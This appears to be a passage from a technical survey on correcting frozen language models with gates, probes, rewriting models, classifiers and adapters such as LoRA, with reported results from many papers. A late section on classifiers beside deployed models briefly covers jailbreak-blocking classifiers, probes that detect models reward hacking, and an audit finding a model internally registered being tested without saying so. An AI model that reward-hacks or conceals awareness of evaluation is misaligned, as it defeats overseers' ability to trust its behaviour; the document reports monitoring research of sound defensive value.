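| Earlier test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
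| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

Adding instructions leaves the question unchanged but changes the feature vector at its last token. This cut GRACE's score by more than half, probably because many inputs no longer fell within the radius of the right key. A jet-pack edit built from the question alone could fail the same way.

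The third row concerns teacher forcing. In the earlier tests, the program supplied the correct beginning of the answer before the model predicted each next token, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. In actual use, the model has to continue from what it has written.

The older scoring also gave credit for partly correct answers and cut off the output at the length of the right answer. Without that cut-off, models often continued with repetition or false statements. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the intended answer, "April 1st", followed by the false statement that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

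In a longer test with 1,000 edits, GRACE left all the unrelated answers intact but fixed only about 2% of the targeted ones. Its high locality therefore looks less impressive, because a gate that rarely opens changes few answers of any kind.

Yang and colleagues did not test methods that give the model the corrected fact as text, and they acknowledge that these may do better on question answering. Fang and colleagues took HoReN's measures from earlier papers, including *WISE*, whose testing procedure Yang and colleagues criticise. HoReN's scores may therefore also be lower under realistic conditions.

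Some of the same researchers replied in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). They argue that fine-tuning had done badly in editing because researchers trained the model fully on one correction before moving to the next. They returned to ordinary training, which goes through all the corrections repeatedly in small batches, and chose more carefully which weights to change. Their method handled 100,000 edits, and models with up to 72 billion weights, without sacrificing general abilities. It suits an operator who can collect corrections and apply them together. But it changes shared weights, so it lacks the guarantee of a closed gate, and the operator can't undo one correction by deleting a row and a column.

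### Reasoning that depends on the corrected fact

Correcting one fact should often change a model's other answers too. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of changing a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. GRACE would not also update the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic. Other editing methods have this problem too. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found a significant gap between performance on edited facts and on facts that depend on them.

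Ye and colleagues explain why this is difficult. Suppose an edit changes which city a model names as a country's capital. Many different sets of weights would make the model name the new city when asked directly, but the model could give different answers about the population of the country's capital depending on the weights. Training on the edited statement alone doesn't determine which of these sets of weights will result.

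However, a model that reasons in steps can first state the new capital and then recall that city's population. When Ye and colleagues applied established editing methods to recent chat models and asked questions in the usual way, a high proportion of the edits carried over to complex questions. The effect was stronger in more capable models. Earlier tests did not show this carry-over because they required the model to give its final answer immediately.

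Step-by-step reasoning can also help gated edits if the gate opens on the model's own wording of the intermediate fact. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores corrections in a memory that responds to particular inputs, so an intermediate reasoning step can activate the corrected entry and influence later steps. It outperformed other methods, including on questions that required four linked facts. A jet-pack's narrow gate seems less likely to open during such reasoning, but Sutton and colleagues did not test this.

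Reasoning can also undo a correction. In one example from *CRANE* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, the model rejected the edited fact in its written reasoning because the fact contradicted the picture. Many editing tests deliberately insert false facts, so true corrections may be rejected less often when the model can check them against other evidence.

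## Can a small separate model catch or rewrite a large model's errors?

A patch for one prompt corrects one answer, but an operator may want to correct a whole kind of error, such as every addition mistake or every dangerous answer. The gate then has to detect errors on questions that nobody has recorded, using either the model's feature vectors or its output text. The replacement answer can come from a second attempt by the same model, from a small model that improves answers, or from a larger model. A gate that finds most errors is of little use if none of these can fix them.

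### Detecting wrong sums from feature vectors

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's feature vectors as input. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) built probes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave the model sums of two three-digit numbers and recorded its feature vector at the equals sign, just before it wrote the result. The model got only about 1% of such sums wrong, so they selected 800 sums with a balance of right and wrong answers.

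Probes on the last few layers predicted the first digit the model was about to write about 92% of the time. They also predicted the first digit of the correct answer more than 90% of the time, although the model got many of these sums wrong. The digits lie roughly on a circle in feature space, so a probe that placed all ten along one straight scale failed, while a probe with a separate linear rule for each digit worked.

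A probe might achieve this by doing the addition itself. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes on an early layer. The probes recovered each digit of the two original numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but none could predict the sum, so the information about the sum seems to come from the model's later layers. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the feature vector contains partial, noisy information about the right answer that the model does not fully use.

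One type of gate compares the digit the model is about to write with the digit a second probe predicts as correct, and opens when they differ. Another is a single small network trained on examples of right and wrong answers. Most versions classified more than 90% of the sums correctly, and the best came close to 95%.

### Why repair can be harder than detection

Sun and colleagues then used a detector trained only on plain sums to correct 685 steps from word problems. It flagged 178 steps that were wrong and 22 that were right. For each flagged step, the program added a short remark to the model's text and had it redo the calculation. These counts follow from the paper's percentages:

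| Content of the remark | Errors fixed, out of 178 | Correct steps spoiled, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| The step looks suspicious | 21 | 0 |
| The step looks incorrect | 21 | 0 |
| The calculation is incorrect | 18 | 0 |
| The step is definitely wrong | 16 | 1 |
| There was an error, so add step by step | 11 | 0 |

Even the best remarks fixed only 11.8% of the errors the detector found. A remark indicates that something is wrong but gives no information about the right answer. The feature vector often contained such information, but this repair method didn't use it.

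Detection was weaker than repair in both Polat and colleagues' chemistry system and SERAC. Their replacement rules drew on a database or a stored correction, so an error was easy to fix once the gate had found it. Detection is easier than repair mainly when the model that made the mistake also has to fix it.

Repairing an error also requires more information than detecting one. A linear gate on Gemma 4 E2B's feature vector of 1,536 numbers needs 1,537 constants. Kishore's output-level module for the same model needs about 34 million, nearly all of them to adjust the scores of 262,144 possible tokens.

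The arithmetic test may make correction look safer than it would be in use, because roughly half of the test's steps were wrong. When the model solved such problems normally, 94% of its properly formatted steps were right. If the gate catches about half of all errors and flags about 6% of correct steps, as the test suggests, then among 1,000 ordinary steps it would flag about 31 errors and 60 correct steps. The remark would fix three or four of those errors, so it would do more harm than good if it made more than about 6% of the flagged correct steps wrong. The best remarks made none of 22 such steps wrong, but a true rate of 6% would produce that result about a quarter of the time.

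A model's second attempt is more likely to succeed if it has more information than the first. *BackPlay* (2026) applies this idea to diffusion language models, which start with a text of blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. A small network attached to the frozen model estimates the probability that each visible token is right. The program blanks out the few tokens rated most likely to be wrong, and the model fills them in again. During training, the small network learns to use later text as evidence about earlier mistakes. Even with the model frozen, the finished text can still get worse if the program blanks out a correct token and the model replaces it with a wrong one.

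### Small models that rewrite answers

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate language model to take a user's question and the base model's finished answer and write a better version of that answer. The separate model needs no access to the base model's weights, so an operator can use it with a model available only as an online service.

For training, the researchers collected answers from several open models to about 27,000 questions. GPT-4, a large Llama 2 model and human annotators revised the answers to follow written principles, leaving unchanged any that already did. Aligner first learned to copy answers exactly and then to correct them. The copying stage worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 examples.

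The researchers justify the training method with a simple bound. One way for the combined system to produce a good answer is for the base model to write a particular flawed answer and for Aligner to turn it into the good one. So:

- chance of the good answer ≥ chance of the flawed answer × chance that Aligner corrects it

The first factor on the right comes from the base model and stays fixed. Training Aligner on recorded pairs of flawed and corrected answers increases the second factor.

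Ji and colleagues tested versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights on 11 base models. The table gives the percentage improvements they report for the 7-billion version:

| Quality and test set | Average of 11 models | Worst result | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, E-Dialogue | 82.5% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| Reasoning, DialogSum | 55.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Helpfulness, BeaverTails | 27.6% | 5.2% | 18.6% |
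| Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | 16.1% | −6.6% | 16.3% |
| Harmlessness, BeaverTails | 21.2% | 2.4% | 25.8% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 26.4% | 4.1% | 28.0% |
| Truthfulness, TruthfulQA | 4.0% | −1.2% | −1.2% |

The paper gives two figures for the average improvement in helpfulness, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the main text. The higher figure is the average of the table's first two rows, and the lower one is the average of the next two.

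Harmlessness improved most for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and least for the largest Llama 2 chat model, which had plenty. On HarmfulQA, that Llama model and two others became less helpful. All three sizes of Aligner also lowered GPT-4's truthfulness score, by 0.2% to 1.2%, although Ji and colleagues say that Aligner adds no false information. A small model can make an answer kinder, safer or more complete without knowing more than the model that wrote it, but it is less likely to notice a factual error in GPT-4's answer.

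Aligner has no separate gate to decide which answers need correction. It processes every answer and has to learn when to copy one unchanged, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve good answers. The averages don't show how many good answers it made worse, which an operator would need to know to calculate harm.

Aligner's main economic advantage is that its training cost doesn't depend on the size of the base model. For a base model with 70 billion weights, the paper estimates that reinforcement learning from human feedback needs 22.5 times the training resources of a 7-billion-weight Aligner. But the operator pays to run a second model on every request, and the user has to wait for the base model to finish its answer before the rewriting starts.

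Later designs reduce that delay by correcting text as it appears. *Stream Aligner* (2025), from some of the same researchers, corrects each sentence, and the base model then continues from the corrected version. Streaming-VR (2025) uses a separate language model to check and refine new text while the base model is still writing.

### Calling a larger model for the repair

If a small model lacks the knowledge to fix an error, a corrector can send the question to a larger one. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to algebra word problems. The base model, Phi-3 Mini, is small enough to run on the operator's own hardware. It turned each problem into a system of equations, which an algebra program then solved.

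The gate uses readable rules instead of a neural network. It opens if the equations have no solution, if there are too many equations, or if Phi-3's answers vary too much over ten attempts. The researchers wrote the candidate rules by hand, and a program selected those that caught the most errors in about 100 labelled examples while limiting false alarms. When the gate opens, GPT-4o receives the problem, the faulty equations and an explanation of which rules they broke.

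In one analysis, repairs by GPT-4o raised the share of flagged answers that were right from 31.2% to 80.9%. GPT-4o corrected 75.7% of the flagged errors and spoiled 7.5% of the correct answers flagged by mistake, so for every 100 flagged answers it fixed about 52 and spoiled about two.

The accuracy of the whole system depends on how many errors the gate finds. The researchers compared several versions on DRAW-1K, a set of 1,000 algebra problems:

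| System | Accuracy | Answers sent to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, one attempt | 75.2% | None |
| Phi-3, majority vote among solvable attempts | 81.9% | None |
| All the rules, repair by Phi-3 | 78.8% | None |
| All the rules, repair by GPT-4o | 85.7% | 36% |
| Solvability check only, repair by GPT-4o | 86.1% | 13% |
| Perfect detection, repair by GPT-4o | 93.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o revises every answer | 91.6% | 100% |

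With the same gate, repair by GPT-4o gave an accuracy 6.9 points higher than repair by Phi-3, so the source of the replacement matters. The gate matters too, since perfect detection would add another 7.7 points. It would also beat sending everything to GPT-4o, because the larger model would never replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Yang, Cornelio and colleagues present the combination of rules and solvability check as their best detector, but on these problems the solvability check alone gave slightly higher accuracy with about a third as many calls to GPT-4o. The other rules did raise accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 69.5% to 74.4%. The full gate already needs ten attempts from Phi-3, and a simple vote among those attempts alone achieves a good part of the improvement on DRAW-1K.

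GPT-4o alone solved 91.6% of the DRAW-1K problems, so the corrector's purpose is to save money rather than reach the highest accuracy. An operator already using the best available base model has no larger model to call.

### Correcting errors during reasoning

Language models often write out pages of working before they answer, and an early mistake can make everything after it useless. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check each equation as soon as the model writes it. Their checker is ordinary code that runs on the CPU, so it doesn't compete with the model for the GPUs.

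The corrector works in four steps:

1. A program finds completed equations in the model's text. It skips definitions and equations that the model is trying to solve, because those are not meant to hold for every value.
2. An algebra system puts numbers into both sides and compares the results. For example, (x + 1)² = x² + 1 fails at x = 2, where the two sides are 9 and 5.
3. If the check fails, the program stops the model and deletes anything written after the faulty line.
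4. The program adds a remark that the line is wrong, with the two values, and the model continues from there.

It allows at most three such corrections per question. Each check takes about 25 thousandths of a second or less, so very little text has to be deleted. The researchers tested three open models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, with five attempts at each:

| Model | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Answers interrupted |
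|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The models wrote 6% to 7% more text with correction. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on answers the checker flagged and hardly changed on the rest, as expected of a gated corrector.

The checker found a faulty equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. Of those answers, 21% to 51% came out right with correction. Some would probably have come out right on a second attempt anyway, so the rise of 6 to 10 points is a better measure of the benefit.

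The program also interrupted many answers that would have been right. Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, so catching 72% of those would mean interrupting only 27% of all answers, but the program interrupted 53%. In the other cases, the model may have corrected its own mistake later, or the checker may have rejected an equation that was valid under the problem's assumptions.

Elimelech and colleagues point out that their method adds no knowledge, so it mainly helps with problems the model solves only some of the time. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model solved in one, two or three of four uncorrected attempts. The checker also can't detect a misread question or a bad strategy if every equation is valid.

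### Classifiers that run beside deployed models

Answers to dangerous requests are much easier to repair, because a refusal can replace them. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers use this approach. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained them on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content.

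*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding classifiers to a model cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden content from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test. The classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. An early prototype had refused far too many harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage version that reduces the extra computation to roughly 1%. A probe on the model's own feature vectors screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which evaluates the request and the answer together. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, or from 3,800 to about 500 false refusals per million harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the classifiers catch all of them, there are still about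 500 false refusals for every 100 justified ones.

Feature vectors may also reveal problems that are hard to see in the text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to get a high score instead of doing the task, and that probes can detect it in real time.

A probe can detect only the kind of problem it was trained on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more general tool that turns a feature vector into a readable description. One copy of the language model writes the description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original vector from it. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented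 that it was being tested without stating this in its output. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so investigators still need to confirm them by other means.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read feature vectors directly. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is concerned that outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A checker like Elimelech and colleagues' would have fewer equations to test when a model writes out less of its reasoning.

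### When the inputs differ from the training data

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly. Sun and colleagues' detectors give an idea of how much accuracy can fall. They trained them on plain sums and then applied them to word problems, first with every step written as an equation and then with the model free to choose its own wording. The last column of this table is an estimate that assumes one step in 20 is wrong and that the detector is equally accurate on right and wrong steps:

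| Where the detector worked | Accuracy | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 50% |
| Word problems, steps written as equations | 85% | 23% |
| Word problems, free wording | 72% | 12% |

A drop in accuracy from 95% to 72% would cut the share of the gate's flags that are correct from one half to one eighth. The accuracy figures hide this effect because they come from balanced test sets.

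Unfamiliar inputs don't explain all of the drop. Detectors trained directly on the structured word problems did hardly better than those trained on plain sums, which suggests that the feature vectors in the word problems contain a weaker signal. There is no such comparison for the free wording, but the best probe for the correct digit was right 69% of the time there, while the best probe for the digit the model was about to write was right 87% of the time. The detector needs both digits, so much of the drop there probably came from a weaker signal for the correct one.

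A checker made of code has no training data, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar data, but the share of errors it catches still depends on the model. Elimelech and colleagues used the same checker for all three models, and it detected between 22% and 72% of wrong answers. An operator who replaces the base model or starts serving different users therefore has to measure detection and false alarms again, even if the gate came with a formal bound on rejection.

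## Can add-on modules give a fixed model new abilities without loss?

Teaching a fixed model to write better Python, follow a sketch or answer questions about a country's medical guidelines takes more than a module that catches wrong sums. Operators usually attach an adapter, a set of new weights trained for that purpose. The original weights don't change, but most adapters are always on, so only tests can show whether the model keeps its older abilities while the adapter is running.

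### How adapters work

Neil Houlsby and colleagues introduced bottleneck adapters for language models in 2019. Inside each layer, the adapter takes the feature vector h and returns:

- h + Uσ(Dh)

The matrix D shrinks the vector to a short list, σ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, and the matrix U expands the list to the original length. With feature vectors of 4,096 numbers and a list of 64, D and U together have 524,288 weights. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. On a standard collection of language tasks, these adapters came within 0.4% of its performance while adding only 3.6% as many weights per task. Sutton and colleagues' jet-pack block has almost the same formula but adds thresholds.

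Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues published in 2021, changes a weight matrix W to:

- W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling constant, and B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, each with 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the number in W. For an input x, A produces 8 numbers, and B turns them into a change to the layer's output. That change is generally zero only if x is at right angles to all 8 rows of A. At rank 1, BA has the same form as ROME's uvᵀ edit, and it affects unrelated inputs for the same reason.

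BA has the same shape as W, so an engineer can add it to W once and run the model at its normal speed. Keeping BA separate instead lets one server hold many adapters for the same base model and switch between them.

Side networks run next to the base model instead of inside its layers. In the simplest version, from Jeffrey Zhang and colleagues in 2019, the system mixes the two outputs:

- αf(x) + (1 − α)s(x)

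where f is the base model, s is the side network and α is a number between 0 and 1. Progressive networks, which Andrei Rusu and colleagues proposed in 2016, add a whole new network, called a column, for each task. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and of the matching layer in every older column. Nothing flows back, so the older columns produce exactly the same outputs as before. The cost grows quickly, because ten columns have 45 pairs to connect. Someone also has to know which column's answer to use.

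ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, adds visual control to a model that generates images from text. The user supplies an extra input c, such as an outline or a human pose. For a block F of the image model, ControlNet calculates:

- F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

F′ is a trainable copy of F. Z₁ and Z₂ are small linear layers whose weights all start at zero, so the second term is zero and the image model is unchanged when training begins. These layers can still learn because, if a connection outputs w × a, the training signal for w is proportional to a, not to w, so w can move away from zero at the first step. LoRA similarly starts B at zero and A at random values. If both started at zero, neither would receive a training signal.

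### Preserved weights and preserved behaviour

In all these designs, the operator can remove the module and get the original model back, although this requires a saved copy of W if a LoRA adapter has been merged into it. Being able to remove the module does not protect the model's behaviour while the module is switched on, as Kishore's experiment with LoRA on Gemma showed. A zero start does not protect it either, because it preserves the original behaviour only until training changes the module.

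Old behaviour is guaranteed only if old tasks bypass the module. In a progressive network, the operator can do this by taking the output from the column trained on the old task. With ControlNet, a user who has no sketch can run the image model alone. A language model usually receives old and new kinds of request through the same text box, so the operator has to add a router or accept whatever the adapter does to older abilities.

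### Does LoRA protect older abilities?

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights on code or maths. They used either 20 billion tokens of ordinary text or a smaller set of questions with answers. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three tests of common sense and school science. The table compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 256, the largest they tried:

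| Training | LoRA: new skill | LoRA: older abilities | Full: new skill | Full: older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% | 26.3% | 54.5% |
| Maths, 20 billion tokens | 20.2% | 61.6% | 29.3% | 61.8% |
| Code questions, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% | 47.0% | 51.2% |
| Maths questions, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% | 64.2% | 59.0% |

LoRA protected older abilities well when the model trained on code, but hardly at all when it trained on maths. At rank 16, a more common choice, the model still scored 63.5% on the older tests after training on 20 billion tokens of code, but only 16.2% on coding.

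LoRA forgets less partly because it learns less. After 4 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on the new skill, close to LoRA's final score, and was only 1.8 points below LoRA on the older tests. In maths, full fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens scored higher than the best LoRA model on both the new skill (22.4% against 20.3%) and the older tests (62.9% against 62.0%).

The breadth and length of training also matter. On a broad mixture of instructions, full fine-tuning scored 66.0% on the older tests after two passes through the data, slightly above LoRA. After six passes, full fine-tuning's score had fallen to 62.1%, while LoRA at rank 16 scored 65.7%.

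Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, argue that Biderman and colleagues' conclusion depends on their choice of learning rates. Biderman and colleagues used the rate that gave each method its best score on the new task. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, so a fair comparison has to include those runs. When Liu and colleagues included them for a small GPT-2 model, they found, for every LoRA result, a fully fine-tuned model that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. They saw the same overall pattern with Llama 2 on maths. The result requires fine-tuning with the same optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) as the model's original training. Joshi and colleagues raised a similar objection to comparisons of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

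LoRA can also lose its advantage when the learning rate is high. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on RoBERTa, a smaller language model, after both had reached the same accuracy on a new task. The model usually forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but at high learning rates it forgot more with LoRA.

Shuttleworth and colleagues trace this to a difference in the weights. Any matrix can be broken down into directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches an input along each one. LoRA often adds strong directions that resemble none of the original ones, which they call intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never did this. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, they reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new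 task by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation that intruder dimensions cause forgetting, and it suggests a way to reduce forgetting without the old training data.

Newer adapter designs do not reliably improve on LoRA. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compared six designs on language and image models, choosing a learning rate for each. Plain LoRA limited forgetting most consistently. DoRA, which learns the size and direction of weights separately, usually scored higher on the new task but forgot somewhat more. PiSSA, which starts by training the strongest directions of the original matrix, often forgot even more. For all six designs, restoring the original matrix's strongest directions after training reduced forgetting more than restoring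 weaker ones.

Li and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers on adapter methods. Only seven clearly documented using separate data to choose among at least three learning rates for both the new method and its main rival. Only nine trained both methods more than once and reported the resulting uncertainty. Published rankings of adapters are therefore weak evidence about which one an operator should use.

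Two other papers from 2026 found that LoRA did not protect a model's existing abilities. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 on official clinical guidelines. With full fine-tuning, the model lost 1.9 or 4.7 points on unrelated tests, depending on the amount of training data. With LoRA, it learned less about the guidelines and lost 6.0 points in one of these settings. The largest losses with LoRA were 11.1 and 14.1 points on an instruction-following test.

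*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports how many answers a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights gained and lost after training meant to add knowledge. These counts for a medical exam follow from the paper's figures:

| | Right before | Errors fixed | Correct answers lost | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 568 | 191 | 264 | 495 |
| LoRA | 568 | 193 | 286 | 475 |

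In the terms used for correctors, LoRA had a gain of 27% and a harm of 50%. It fixed almost as many errors as full fine-tuning but spoiled slightly more correct answers. On a general-knowledge test, both methods fixed the same number of errors, but LoRA spoiled 176 correct answers and full fine-tuning spoiled 188.

### When can a small adapter learn as much as the whole model?

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA often learns as well as full fine-tuning when the adapter is large enough for the task. In its experiments on Llama and Qwen models, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized training sets. This required adapters on all layers, especially the feed-forward blocks, and a learning rate about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. LoRA learned less efficiently when the training set was too large for the adapter's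 capacity.

In reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by how little information the training provides. Training on 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each gives 320,000 right-or-wrong scores, each carrying at most one bit of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million weights, almost ten times as many as there are bits to store.

LoRA also needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning per training step. For each matrix, full fine-tuning calculates the output, passes the error signal back and works out a change for every weight. These three operations take about the same amount of computation, and LoRA avoids nearly all of the third.

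Because these experiments measured only learning, they don't show whether adapters protect older abilities. An adapter that learns as much as the whole model may still be an economical choice.

A developer can protect a model's older abilities by restricting how the adapter changes during training. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the adapter more heavily the more they are likely to affect older tasks, much as elastic weight consolidation does for ordinary weights. This kept older abilities roughly 4 points higher than plain LoRA did. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made the model learn less or more slowly.

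### Storing new facts in a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limited forgetting much more by changing only weights that few other inputs use. In one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced the feed-forward block with a memory of one million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer makes four searches, finds the 32 closest keys in each, and combines their values.

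Training on new material takes three steps:

1. Count how often the new batch of text uses each slot.
2. Give each slot a score that is high if this batch uses it often and ordinary text rarely does.
3. Train only the values of the highest-scoring slots, and freeze everything else.

If c is the slot's share of all memory uses in the batch, and b is the number of 1,000 batches of ordinary text that use the slot at all, the score is:

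- c × log(1,001/(b + 1))

Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the uses but appears in 900 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.05 × 0.105, or about 0.005. Another slot accounts for 1% of the uses but appears in only 4 ordinary batches, scoring 0.01 × 5.3, or about 0.053. The second slot ranks far higher despite its smaller share of uses. The first probably helps with something general, such as grammar.

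Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, training at most 500 slots at a time. They then measured its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall in the older score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The memory method learned at least as many of the new facts. It also forgot less when the model learned from Wikipedia passages. The final comparison used a different optimizer for the memory method, but its advantage remained when all three methods used the same one. Training every slot the model used to process the new text still caused catastrophic forgetting, so a memory layer alone did not prevent it.

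Because the keys used to search for slots and the rest of the model stay fixed, the model's output is exactly the same as before for any text that uses none of the changed slots. This is a stronger guarantee than LoRA offers, but it covers fewer texts as changes accumulate. Each token can use up to 128 slots, and 1,000 updates of 500 slots each could change up to half a million.

Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of training, so the method was not an add-on for an existing system. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models. Here too, the model learned new facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught it little and made it much worse at school maths.

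### Several adapters and a router

An operator who needs several new abilities can train them one after another into the same model or keep a separate adapter for each. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested the first option by training RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. The model lost earlier abilities much faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, because each task added new intruder dimensions. They conclude that the adapters should stay separate.

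In another sequential experiment, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on a series of language tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but the fully fine-tuned model still finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%). The LoRA model must have learned the tasks much less well in the first place, which makes a low forgetting score easier to achieve.

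Separate adapters avoid interference in the weights, but something has to choose between them. If the user opens a translation app, the app can load the translation adapter and no guess is needed. In a general chatbot, a router has to infer the task from the request. It can select one adapter, or combine several by using the weights:

- W + p₁B₁A₁ + p₂B₂A₂ + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on show how strongly each adapter applies. If these numbers are small but never exactly zero, every adapter is always on. To preserve the base model's behaviour exactly, the router must be able to set all of them to zero.

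An invented example shows what routing errors cost. Suppose a legal adapter improves answers to legal questions but makes general ones worse. The router sends it 90% of legal questions and, by mistake, 5% of general ones. If these mistakes are unrelated to how hard the questions are, the accuracies are:

| | General questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 80% | 50% |
| Adapter always on | 70% | 80% |
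| Adapter with router | 79.5% | 77% |

With the router, the model regains nearly all of its general ability but loses a little of its new legal ability. The router can mistakenly send a general question to the legal adapter, or it can miss a legal question, which then just gets the base model's answer. Adding a second adapter for medicine means the router can also send a legal question to the medical adapter. That may produce a worse answer than the base model would have given, so the router should use no adapter when its confidence is low.

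The mistakes will cluster on borderline requests, such as a question about consent to surgery, so an operator has to measure accuracy on these separately. In a language model, choosing a new adapter for each token adds another risk, because one wrong choice can affect the rest of the answer.

In *Augmented Artificial Intelligence*, Gorban and colleagues propose reducing the dependence on one routing decision by sending each problem to more experts than necessary. A manager program chooses the experts based on their past results. The system then uses the most confident answer or takes a vote among the most confident experts. This fails if an expert is confidently wrong outside its own area, so each expert is trained to answer its own cases correctly and confidently, but only to avoid large mistakes on other experts' cases.

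### Passing a skill from one system to another

A LoRA adapter generally can't move to a model with a different design, since BA must have the same shape as the matrix it changes. Even when the shapes match, training fitted the adapter to the original model's features. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues proposed transferring skills through correctors instead. Their method needs only the outputs of the system that has the skill, called the teacher, and works in four steps:

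1. The teacher and the student label the same inputs.
2. If they agree and the student is confident enough, nothing changes.
3. If they disagree, or the student's confidence is too low, the program records the case as a student error.
4. The engineer groups the recorded errors into clusters and builds a corrector for each cluster.

The student's weights stay fixed. The teacher labels the inputs, so people don't have to label them, and the inputs can be randomly generated instead of collected from real use. In principle, a pedestrian detector in a new camera could learn from an older detector without the older one's training data. But the student's feature vectors must contain enough information to distinguish its errors from its correct outputs, and correctors built from artificial inputs may work less well on real ones.

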